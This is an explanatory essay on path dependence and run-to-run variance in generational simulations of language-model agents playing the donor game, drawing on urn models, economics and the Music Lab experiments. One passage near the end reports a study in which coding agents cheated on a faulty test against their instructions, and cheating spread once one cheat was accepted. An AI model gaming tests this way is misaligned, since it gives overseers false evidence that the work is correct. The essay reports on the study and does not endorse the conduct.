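# Path dependence and run-to-run variance in generational simulations of agent cooperation

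## A generational experiment on cooperation and its five runs per model

Generational simulations of cooperation are computer experiments in which a small population of agents plays a game for points. The better performers stay on, and newcomers who have learned something from them replace the rest. Researchers repeat this cycle to see whether cooperation spreads or decays. In older work, each agent was a few lines of code. More recently, researchers have used language-model agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) receives a written description of its situation and answers with a decision that a program carries out.

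Two generational simulations of cooperation with identical settings can end in opposite ways, one with agents giving generously and the other with them giving almost nothing. Because each simulation costs money, researchers often run only a handful, which makes it hard to tell how much an outcome reflects the model and how much it reflects luck in the first few moves.

Aron Vallinder, an independent researcher, and Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind observed this property early, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). They tested whether a society made up entirely of copies of one model could develop a norm of generosity over successive generations, even though each agent had a reason to be selfish. They treated the generations as an idealised picture of deployment, in which companies keep releasing new models and users replace the agents that serve them badly.

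### The donor game

The experiment used the donor game, a standard tool for studying cooperation among strangers. Each round pairs individuals at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. In the textbook version, the donor can give up an amount *c* to give the recipient a benefit *b*, or do nothing. When *b* is larger than *c*, everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each individual does better in the short run by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts from others.

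Partners change, so a donor cannot count on the recipient to return the favour. Giving can still persist through indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B because doing so makes it more likely that C, who knows about it, will help A later. This depends on reputation. In the simplest model, each gift raises the donor's "image score", each refusal lowers it, and donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. If *qb* > *c*, this rule resists free riders who never give. Here *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *c* is what the donor gives up. A free rider saves *c* by refusing but risks losing *b* if the next donor has heard about it. If the recipient gets twice what the donor gives, *b* is 2*c*, and donors need to know the recipient's score more than half the time.

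Image scoring is known to be vulnerable to free riders. While everyone cooperates, agents that give to everybody do just as well as those that use image scoring, so they can multiply. Once there are enough of them, free riders can exploit them. The theoretical remedy is to also consider whom the recipient refused to help, because refusing a cheat should not harm an agent's reputation. Theorists have found eight norms that keep cooperation stable when reputations are simply good or bad, and all eight treat refusing a cheat as justified punishment.

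### One run, step by step

A run is one complete simulation, from the first generation to the last. In Vallinder and Hughes' design, it begins with twelve agents running the same model. Each agent reads the rules. Everyone starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient receives double that amount. The two roles alternate from round to round. Each agent also reads that its goal is to hold as many units as possible after the final round, and that the best-performing half will survive and play on. It then reasons step by step and writes its strategy in a single sentence. One first-generation Claude strategy was to give 40% at first, then give the average of the three most recent donations it could see, but never less than 10% or more than 70%.

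Then the agents play twelve rounds. Before each decision, the donor sees its own strategy, what both parties currently hold, and a short record of past behaviour. The record covers what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the receiver of that gift had given the round before, and one more step back in the same chain. Agents can use this record to form reputations, including the second-order kind that justified punishment requires. Vallinder and Hughes supplied the information without programming reputation in, to see whether the agents would use it.

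The experimenters also withheld the number of rounds from the agents. An agent that knew the twelfth round was the last would have no selfish reason to give in that round, hence none in the eleventh, and so on back to the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a later study of gossip among self-interested agents, objects that the game is still finite, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. That is true of the game as formally defined, but the objection is weaker for agents that cannot tell which round is last. It still means that a society of GPT-4o agents that gives very little is not obviously making a mistake.

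The design also works less well than described in ruling out direct reciprocity. The pairings are supposed to ensure that no two agents meet twice. If roles strictly alternate, however, the twelve agents fall into two fixed groups of six that take turns giving to each other, so each agent has only six possible partners for twelve rounds. No donor need give to the same recipient twice, but pairs must meet again with the roles reversed, which leaves some scope for repaying a favour directly.

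In each generation, the program runs the twelve-round game twice, because the last round favours the agents receiving in it. It wipes resources and records between the two games and makes every agent a final-round recipient once. The six agents with the highest average final resources survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, which the prompt presents as advice from the best-performing half, and each modifies that advice into its own strategy. The survivors and newcomers play again in the next generation. A run lasts ten of these cycles of play, selection and replacement.

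A run therefore contains 1,440 donation decisions and 66 written strategies. Only the twelve strategies that the first generation writes from the bare rules are produced without any influence from earlier agents.

Two runs with the same model and instructions can differ partly because agents are paired at random. The larger reason is that a language model produces text by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature affects this draw. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and as the temperature rises, it picks unlikely tokens more often. Vallinder and Hughes used a temperature of 0.8, and in the first generation this random sampling is the only source of variety among strategies.

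In most simulations, a researcher can replay a run exactly by reusing its seed, the starting number that determines all of the program's random choices. Not every commercial model let users set a seed, so Vallinder and Hughes sampled from all the models without one. As a result, nobody can replay one of their runs to find out where its course changed. In their abstract and captions they refer to different "random seeds", which in practice can only mean different runs.

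The experiment included five main runs for each of three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A Claude run cost $10.21, a GPT-4o run $6.90 and a Gemini run $0.09, so the fifteen runs cost $86 in total.

### How the runs ended

The measure of success is the average amount that agents hold at the end of a generation's game. Because every gift doubles, a society can only grow richer by giving, and the ceiling, if every donor always gives everything, is 30,720 units each. The measure is very uneven, though. Suppose all agents give the same fixed share in every round. The rules then determine the result:

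| Share given in every round | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | about 240 |
| 54% | about 550 |
| 75% | about 3,500 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Gifts compound, so raising generosity by ten percentage points in the middle of the range more than doubles final resources, while the same increase near the bottom adds only a few units. Average final resources therefore depend heavily on the most generous runs.

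Only Claude's five-run average rises across the ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes also plotted each run separately, and these plots are more informative. They use a different scale for each model, reaching 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

Cooperation increased in three of the five Claude runs but not in the other two, and the differences between the runs grew in the later generations.

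All five GPT-4o runs declined. This is the most uniform result in the study and also the smallest, with all changes falling within a few dozen units. But "tiny" may understate the change in behavior, because in the table a society that halves its giving from 20% to 10% loses only about 18 units. The strategies clearly changed. One first-generation GPT-4o agent proposed to open with a gift of 20%, while tenth-generation agents proposed to open with 6% or 1%.

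Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a different pattern. In several of its runs, cooperation rose for some generations and then fell in what the authors call a "cooperation crash". In *Claude Cooperates!*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described Gemini runs that go up for a while and then peter out. An average over five such runs looks nearly flat and hides these rises and falls.

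To explain Claude's rise, the authors took the best-scoring run of each model and tracked the donation rate, the share of its resources that an agent gives away as donor. The rate grew by an average of 4.35% per generation in Claude's run and 1.23% in Gemini's, and shrank by 1.65% in GPT-4o's. The authors considered three explanations. The first was that Claude agents might start out more generous, and they did, though only slightly more so than Gemini agents. The second was that Claude's strategies might punish free riders better, so that generous agents survive more often. The survivors were the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run, but the authors thought the effect quite weak. The third was that, regardless of which agents survive, Claude might tend to write new strategies that are more generous than the ones it has just read, and GPT-4o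 less generous ones.

The last possibility is mutation bias, which would change the meaning of the whole result because cooperation could then rise without selection, as each rewriting nudges the strategies upwards. The numbers looked consistent with this. Vallinder and Hughes said that a proper test would compare new agents against a fixed background population, but left it for later. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed the same concern in a different setting by adding a condition in which the program removes agents at random. The donor-game evidence also comes from only one run per model, chosen because it had turned out best. A run chosen this way is likely to contain whatever leads to good outcomes, including luck.

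The evidence on reputation is mixed too. Cutting the record that donors see from three links to one made Claude's cooperation emerge less strongly and erased Gemini's modest gains, so the extra information did seem to matter. But in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes reported preliminary tests in which Claude agents treated a recipient who had refused to give to a cheat much like one who had refused an honest partner. If that holds up, Claude societies became generous without the norm of justified punishment that theory calls for. Changing the gift multiplier to 1.5 or 3 made less difference, as Claude's cooperation still rose, GPT-4o's still fell and Gemini's still changed little.

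### The same game with punishment

In human experiments, letting people pay to punish one another often supports cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran a second version in which a donor could spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. They again did five runs per model.

More of the Claude runs now showed substantial growth, and their average was somewhat higher, but the runs still varied widely. Gemini societies became much poorer because their agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters. The GPT-4o runs varied slightly more than before, and cooperation still did not emerge.

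For Claude the figure was 0.06%. Five runs contain 7,200 encounters, so if the percentage covers all of them, Claude agents punished somebody about four times. The authors conclude that Claude can use punishment to reach higher scores. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to raise scores, since the prompt warned every agent that others might punish it too, and an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out. This second batch of five runs may also have had a luckier draw of opening strategies than the first. Scores varied so much within both batches that comparing their averages cannot separate these explanations.

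### The first generation

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that the two Claude runs that failed in the original game began with lower average donations than the three that succeeded. In the first generation, before any selection or copying, agents in the failed runs gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. The highest failed run and the lowest successful run were three percentage points apart.

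From this they hypothesized that there may be a threshold of initial cooperation below which a society of agents is "doomed to mutual defection". In the abstract they describe this more generally as an understudied "sensitive dependence on initial conditions", and Vallinder and Hughes (2025) repeat the point in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, a three-page conference version. If they are right, the twelve opening strategies, which differ between runs only because of random sampling from the model, strongly influence how much the tenth generation cooperates.

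A mechanism for this is easy to imagine. Under most of the Claude strategies, an agent gives roughly what it has seen others give, so early generosity or stinginess would reinforce itself. However, the first-generation rate averages behavior over a whole generation, during which the agents were already responding to one another. It therefore reflects some effects of the opening strategies as well as the strategies themselves, and is not quite a starting condition. The hypothesis also rests on the same five runs that suggested it.

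The supplement to the 2024 paper includes a plot of ten additional Claude runs with the same settings. The text does not report their first-generation donation rates or how many succeeded, and the threshold discussion does not use them.

### "Reliably"

Vallinder and Hughes write in their closing discussion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities", especially with punishment available. But earlier in the paper they write that Claude's success "is not guaranteed" and report that it did not succeed in two of five runs. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that cooperation among Claude agents increased over the generations "often, though not always".

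These results no longer matter much as facts about particular products. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) already classes the three models as older ones. In that study, which used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a different game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The old models are also becoming unavailable. GitHub's *Claude Sonnet 3.5 deprecated, Claude Haiku 4.5 available in Copilot Free* (2025) announced the withdrawal of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its coding assistant in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists even the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired during 2026. Adding a sixth run to the original five would now require access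 to the old models as well as another ten dollars.

With a dozen agents, ten generations and a handful of runs, the experiment is inexpensive and easy to follow, and Vallinder and Hughes hoped it would inspire a new class of benchmark for comparing models. A benchmark result describes a model, but each of their fifteen main runs, five per model, recorded the history of one small society. For Claude, those histories came out in two quite different ways. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates", "Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates about three times in five" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates if its first generation gives away half" are separate claims, and each would need different evidence.

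## What path dependence is and what it is confused with

A process is path-dependent if changing an early state, with everything else held fixed, lastingly changes the probabilities of later outcomes. The claim that Claude societies cooperate only if their first generation is generous enough is therefore a claim that the donor game is path-dependent, which is stronger than the claim that runs end differently.

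Let *S* be an early state, such as the average donation in the first generation, and let *X*ₜ be the outcome at generation *t*. The process is path-dependent if, for two possible early states *a* and *b*, the distributions P(*X*ₜ | *S* = *a*) and P(*X*ₜ | *S* = *b*) stay apart however large *t* becomes. If they differ for a while and then merge, the early state had only a temporary effect.

Path dependence requires only that the early state affect the outcome, not that it determine it. If a generous start raised a society's chance of ending up cooperative from 30% to 80%, that would be path dependence, even though a fifth of the societies with generous starts would still not end up cooperative. A single run therefore can't show path dependence, because it has only one beginning.

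Many writers use the term more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, tried to make it more precise, mainly by distinguishing outcome dependence, where what happens in one period depends on what happened before, from equilibrium dependence, where the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on history. Path dependence as defined above is equilibrium dependence. Elected office in early Stuart England, where men took turns, had only outcome dependence. Who held a seat depended on who had held it last, but over time each eligible man held it about equally often.

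Page also describes early-path dependence, in which later outcomes depend only on events up to some early period. This is closest to Vallinder and Hughes's suggestion that a threshold in the first generation determines how a society turns out.

### Two urns

The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

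If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. Early draws change the share of red much more than later ones do. Once the urn holds 100 balls, adding one changes the share by less than a percentage point. The expected change at each draw is zero, so the share has no steady drift in either direction, and with probability one it converges to a limit.

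The share of red can settle at very different values in different runs, such as 10%, 63% or 97%. The sequence red, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The sequence blue, red, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. The other two sequences with exactly three reds have the same probability, so the chance of three reds in four draws is 4/20, or one in five. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are each one in five as well. After any number of draws, every possible count of red balls is equally likely.

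Page's Balancing Process changes one rule: each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. When red balls outnumber blue, red draws become more likely, and these add blue balls, so the share of red always returns to one half. The table gives the average share of red balls, separating runs by the colour of their first draw.

| Draws so far | Pólya urn, first draw red | Pólya urn, first draw blue | Balancing urn, first draw red | Balancing urn, first draw blue |
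|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The first draw affects what comes next in both urns, but the effect lasts only in the Pólya urn. If the first ball drawn from the Pólya urn is red, the urn ends up with a red majority three times in four.

Runs of the balancing urn still vary after ten draws, though by then the first draw hardly matters. The standard deviation of the share across runs, which measures how far runs typically lie from the average, is about 8 percentage points, compared with 26 for the Pólya urn. After a thousand draws, it is 1 point for the balancing urn and 29 for the Pólya urn.

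Page would not call the Pólya urn path-dependent, because only the numbers of red and blue draws matter in it, not their order. He reserves "path" for processes in which order can matter as well, and coined the anagram "phat dependence" for the urn. His distinction in terms is reasonable, and historians usually care about sequence. But the donor-game hypothesis concerns whether an early state changes the long run, as it does in the Pólya urn.

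Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to raise a more awkward difficulty. A process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from any state to any other. The donor game comes close to meeting these conditions. Each new generation depends on the survivors' strategies and scores, the rules stay the same, and a model sampling at a temperature above zero has some chance, however small, of writing almost any strategy. Given unlimited time, a miserly society would probably become generous at some point, and a generous one would probably become miserly.

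In the strictest sense, this may mean that the donor game cannot be path-dependent. But Page adds that with very many states the equilibrium can take so long to arrive that it "becomes a meaningless prediction". In practice, "lastingly" has to mean for as long as anyone cares about, so a claim of path dependence should specify the number of generations it covers.

### Competing technologies

The classic statement of path dependence comes from economics. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a market in which two new technologies compete to replace an old one. The 1989 journal version has over 13,000 citations, according to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page's introduction to a reprint of it.

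Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half naturally prefer technology B. A buyer's benefit from a technology is a fixed amount, which reflects that natural preference, plus an amount *r* for each person who has already adopted it. When *r* is positive, a technology gets better as more people adopt it, for example because more users lead to more improvements.

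Suppose a natural preference is worth 5 units and each earlier adopter adds 1. While the technologies are nearly level, everyone follows their own taste, and each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is 6 ahead, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on. The same happens to B if it gets 6 ahead. If the technologies start level, each is equally likely to win, and it takes 36 choices on average for one to get 6 ahead. An early lead of 3 raises A's chance of winning to 75%.

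If *r* is negative, so that popularity makes a technology worse, both types of buyer switch to whichever technology is behind, and the lead stays within fixed bounds. If *r* is zero, all buyers follow their own taste. The lead then wanders without limit, but it grows so much more slowly than the number of buyers that each technology's market share still tends to one half. Arthur calls these two cases ergodic, meaning that different sequences of chance events lead to the same final market shares, whereas the process with positive *r* is non-ergodic.

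Increasing returns alone do not guarantee path dependence. Arthur suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars because of a small, temporary advantage in the 1890s. Page, who also considers electric cars, accepts that all the technologies had increasing returns but thinks petrol's were much larger, because people could carry fuel in a can to farms without electricity. He argues that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would probably win almost every time. The disagreement is hard to settle because that history happened only once.

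### Four things that look similar

Suppose a hundred runs are plotted with generations on the x-axis and the donation rate on the y-axis. Under path dependence, the lines spread out from a similar start and then largely keep their positions. If there is a threshold, the lines gather into a high band and a low band, with few lines in between and few late crossings. If the process resembles a Pólya urn, the lines settle at all heights without forming bands.

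Noise around a single outcome also makes runs differ. In this case, every run fluctuates around the same level of cooperation, and the ranking of the runs keeps changing. A run that is above average in generation three is no more likely than any other to be above average in generation nine. A researcher who looks at only one generation could mistake the spread for lasting differences.

Drift is change in a population's make-up caused by chance in who survives and is copied. When nothing keeps a population in the state it reached by chance, its course resembles Arthur's case with *r* at zero. The lines keep spreading out, but they also keep crossing and form no bands. The advantage of an early lead fades slowly. A technology that is 3 adopters ahead has about a 62% chance of being ahead after another 100 choices, and about 51% after another 10,000. Over ten generations, this kind of drift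 could easily look like path dependence.

A slow trend that has not yet finished can look much like path dependence. All runs may be heading for the same level of cooperation, some faster than others. They spread apart partway through and converge by the end, so a plot that stops early shows a wide gap that would later have closed. The main clue is that the slower runs are still moving towards the faster ones.

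Chaos, in the strict sense, involves no chance. One example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The tenth result is about 0.04 if *x* starts at 0.300 and about 0.62 if it starts at 0.301. On a plot, runs from exactly the same starting point would coincide, while runs from neighbouring points would stay together briefly and then separate, crossing repeatedly. The starting point determines every value in a run of this example, but the long-run proportion of time spent in each part of the range is the same for almost any starting point.

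Vallinder and Hughes' phrase "sensitive dependence on initial conditions" comes from chaos theory, and Page lists its confusion with early-path dependence among the common misunderstandings of the subject. In its strict sense, it is stronger than path dependence in that the starting point fixes the entire course, but weaker in that the long-run distribution need not depend on the start, as the last example shows. The donor game does not fit this strict sense, because the same twelve opening strategies could lead to different histories as the model goes on sampling. In a looser sense, the phrase means only that runs which began a little differently ended very differently. This is also weaker than path dependence, because the early difference may not have caused the later one. The threshold hypothesis is better understood as a claim that first-generation generosity changes the odds of later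 outcomes.

### Music Lab

Unlike historians, who have only one history to study, experimenters can create several. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005, with 14,341 participants in total. In each experiment, a fifth of the participants chose independently, seeing only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people. These participants could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

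The songs' rankings came to differ between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this by averaging the difference in a song's share of downloads over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Chance alone would produce some difference, because a song received only about 20 downloads per world on average. To estimate how much, they randomly split the independent participants into two groups a thousand times and measured the differences between the groups in the same way.

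In both experiments the worlds differed from one another more than the random groups did. The worlds differed more in the second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The random groups measure how much outcomes vary when participants cannot influence one another, a baseline the donor-game study lacks. They show that influence increased the spread between worlds, but not that the early leads would have lasted.

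Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would have changed little, because their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. But when van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, the ranking moved closer to that of the independent participants in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Later downloads made without social influence would have scored about 0.79 and 0.75, so the correction was almost complete in the first experiment but not in the second.

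The two findings are compatible, since a song can have a much larger share in one world than in another even if the songs rank in the same order in both. Van de Rijt accepts that influence exaggerates the success of popular songs, but doubts that it can usually keep a worse song ahead of a better one. If he is right, much of the differences between worlds came from a slow trend that had not yet finished.

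Setting the early state deliberately is a more direct test. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity counts in an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real to some extent. Van de Rijt's reanalysis again found that the better songs were catching up when the experiment ended.

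He then ran a longer test, in which 5,068 people recruited online chose between pairs of options such as pictures, pieces of music or invented election candidates. In each of seven pairs, he gave the less appealing option a false head start of about 93% of the recorded choices. The more appealing option still ended with a majority in all seven. The worse option locked in only when he restricted people to options that earlier participants had passed on to them, and then in two cases out of seven.

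*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) explains why some early leads last and others do not. It compares the share of people who have chosen an option so far with the probability that the next person will choose it. If 80% have chosen the option but the next person has a 0.6 probability of choosing it, the lead will shrink. A less appealing option can keep a majority only if, at some share above one half, the probability that the next person will choose it is higher than that share.

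A strong reaction to a bare majority can be enough for lock-in. Suppose 40% of people would choose the worse option if the two were equally popular. If a slight lead raises that share to more than half, the worse option can become locked in. In the three sets of experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, this condition correctly predicted most cases of lock-in.

In Music Lab, participants chose among songs that never changed, whereas new agents in the donor game rewrite the strategies they inherit. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) is closer to the donor game. Its 1,008 participants looked at a collection of images and then added a drawing of their own. When they could see how popular the images were, they preferred to build on the popular ones, and diversity fell. Popularity can evidently shape what people create as well as what they choose,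 though this result does not show how long an early favourite stays ahead.

### Three patterns in the donor game

Variance alone does not prove path dependence. Suppose 60% of runs end in cooperation in each of two simulations. In one, the generosity of the first generation determines the outcome. In the other, a chance event in generation nine determines it, and nothing earlier has any effect. The final results would have the same spread, so researchers who recorded only the endings could not tell the two simulations apart, however many runs they added. They would need to find out whether different early states lead to different odds of cooperation, ideally by imposing those states, as van de Rijt did with his false head starts.

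Vallinder and Hughes found three patterns, and only Claude's, in which some runs succeeded and others failed, suggests path dependence. The two failed runs had the least generous first generations, which is what we would expect if cooperation depended on initial generosity exceeding a threshold. But five runs are too few to distinguish two separate groups of outcomes from a continuous spread, and the failed runs might have reached cooperation with more generations. Measuring success by final resources also makes the gap between runs look wider.

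The GPT-4o runs show no sign of path dependence. Cooperation declined in all five despite their different opening strategies, as one would expect if GPT-4o societies reach the same outcome wherever they start. This doesn't rule out path dependence, because all five societies may have started on the same side of a threshold. Their opening strategies were fairly stingy, and the experiment did not include a GPT-4o society that began with generous ones. The runs do show that the ordinary variation in GPT-4o's opening strategies was not enough to prevent the decline.

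Gemini's pattern of rise and crash is, if anything, evidence against a lasting effect of early success. A society that cooperates more and more for several generations and then collapses has lost whatever advantage its start gave it. If crashes come at different times, runs will differ greatly in the middle generations, when one is near its peak and another has already fallen, even if all are heading for the same low level. The early state might still influence when the crash comes. That would be outcome dependence in Page's terms, and it would not change the long-run equilibrium.

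## How a chance difference in the first generation can become a lasting one

An early difference in generosity can affect the tenth generation of a donor-game society only if it survives nine generation changes. At each one, six newcomers replace half the agents and write their own strategies. If two societies of the same model start three percentage points apart, the gap grows when each generation multiplies it by more than one. With a multiplier of 0.9, 39% of the gap remains in the tenth generation and less than 1% in the fiftieth. Whether the initial gap lasts depends on which steps widen it and which narrow it.

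### From a word to a strategy

The difference can begin with a single token. An agent writing its strategy may be about equally likely to continue with "40%" or "50%". Chances of 55% and 45% at a temperature of 1 would become 56% and 44% at the 0.8 that Vallinder and Hughes used, which is still close to a coin toss. The strategy then appears in the agent's prompt before every donation, so the number can affect each donation for as long as the agent survives.

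In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested how much a near tie between two tokens can matter. Five agents, all running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, discussed health-financing policy for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The model always picked its most likely token, so the researchers could replay a discussion exactly. They nudged the model's internal state once, while it was producing a token they had selected, and could attribute any change to that nudge.

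The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the model's first and second choices were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the first choice was far ahead. Some of the nudges were very large, but the difference remained when the two largest sizes were excluded, with changes in 142 of 3,840 near-tied trials and none of the other 1,920.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15. In four, the agents' stated preferences or the group's decision changed, and three discussions ended with a different final decision. The researchers selected these cases, so three in fifteen is not an estimate of how often a changed word changes a decision. The results show only that a changed word can change the final decision, and that it often does not. In the donor game, random sampling produces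 such changes without deliberate intervention, and the words that can change include the numbers agents use to decide what to give.

### From twelve strategies to one donation rate

A little luck is enough to separate a failed Claude run from a successful one. The average for twelve agents rises from 47% to 50% if four of them each give nine percentage points more.

Most donations are also responses to other donations. Agents make 144 donations per generation, and only 12, one per agent, come in the first round, when the donor knows nothing about the recipient's past. Later donations depend on how agents respond to earlier ones under their strategies, and the example strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print differ a great deal in this respect. The differences are easiest to see if we imagine a society where everyone follows the same strategy and read that strategy's percentages as percentage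 points.

A first-generation Claude agent planned to give the average of the donations it could see, within limits. If every agent does this, the group stays close to whatever level its first donations happened to set, because nothing pushes the average up or down. The earliest donations therefore matter most, as the earliest draws do in a Pólya urn.

A first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20%, then add ten points if the recipient had given more than half and subtract ten if it had given less, with a floor of 10%. Copies of this agent playing each other drop to 10% and stay there. If they had opened at 60%, they would have climbed instead, because the strategy's threshold is exactly 50%.

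By the tenth generation, the examples differed more. One GPT-4o strategy raised its donation only after seeing somebody give more than 50%, but never gave more than 42% itself, so copies of it could never trigger an increase among themselves. A Claude strategy opened at 62% and then gave 19 points more than a weighted average of the donations it saw, up to a cap of 89%. Copies of it reach the cap by about the third round. They would also recover from a period of low donations, since the strategy gives 33% to a recipient that gave only 10%. Each example is a single strategy from a more varied society, but together they show how later generations can write a threshold into their strategies or remove it.

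The best measurements of how behaviour spreads between agents come from a different task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

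The first accepted cheat in the record accounted for most of the increase in cheating. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, 86% when it contained one and 94% when it contained three. Whether one cheat happens to be accepted early on can therefore determine whether most of a team cheats.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. On one problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater.

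Generosity probably spreads more slowly than cheating. An agent either cheats or doesn't, and seeing a teammate cheat shows it how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass. A donor that sees a gift of 55% when it might have expected 50% gets a much weaker signal.

### Six survivors and their advice

Newcomers read only the six survivors' advice, not the strategies of the agents that dropped out, so they cannot tell whether the survivors got ahead through generosity, stinginess or luck.

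The founders soon disappear. If survival were random, six of the original twelve would remain in the second generation, three in the third and fewer than one, on average, in the fifth. Any difference from the first generation that lasts to the tenth has almost certainly been passed on through advice.

Pilgrim and colleagues traced agents back to their founders in a simulated market where 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each new agent received a rewritten version of one existing agent's instructions. When the market charged agents for every token they produced, one founder's line took over the whole population in eight of ten runs. When the program removed agents at random, this never happened, and an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived. Both conditions replaced about two agents per round, so the takeovers came from selection rather than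 turnover alone, as new agents descended only from the most profitable ones.

These takeovers did not make the runs diverge. In the market that charged for tokens, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and no run finished above any run from a market that rewarded accuracy. Every surviving lineage can therefore descend from one founder without that founder's peculiarities determining how the population behaves.

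In the donor game, each newcomer reads six strategies instead of one. If it blends them, its own strategy will tend to be close to their average. Blending preserves an early difference between two societies but leaves less variety within each for selection to act on.

### Drift and fixation

Luck also affects who survives. Suppose six agents are generous, six are stingy, and generosity doesn't affect which six survive. The survivors split evenly only 43% of the time, four to two 49% of the time, and more unevenly the remaining 8%. Newcomers then take advice from whichever type is in the majority.

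Sampling error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of population size. If half the strategies in a large pool are generous, the generous share of a random sample of 12 has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a sample of 48 and 1.4 points for a sample of 1,200.

Biologists often study drift with the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual, so the population size *N* never changes. A new variant that neither helps nor harms its carrier, called neutral, takes over the population with probability 1/*N*, because everyone alive will eventually descend from one of the *N* individuals present at the start, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. In a population of twelve, the chance is 8.3%.

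Such a takeover, called fixation, is slow. In a Moran population of twelve, a neutral variant that takes over needs 132 replacements on average to do so, whereas a ten-generation donor game contains 54. The comparison is loose, because newcomers in the donor game rewrite strategies instead of copying them, but it suggests that with drift alone, a run would often end before any variant had taken over.

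### Why cooperation can need a critical share

*Public goods games on any population structure* counts cooperation as favoured by evolution if a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is greater than 1/*N*, the chance for a neutral variant. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues worked out when this happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*). Their cooperators play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and their defectors never cooperate.

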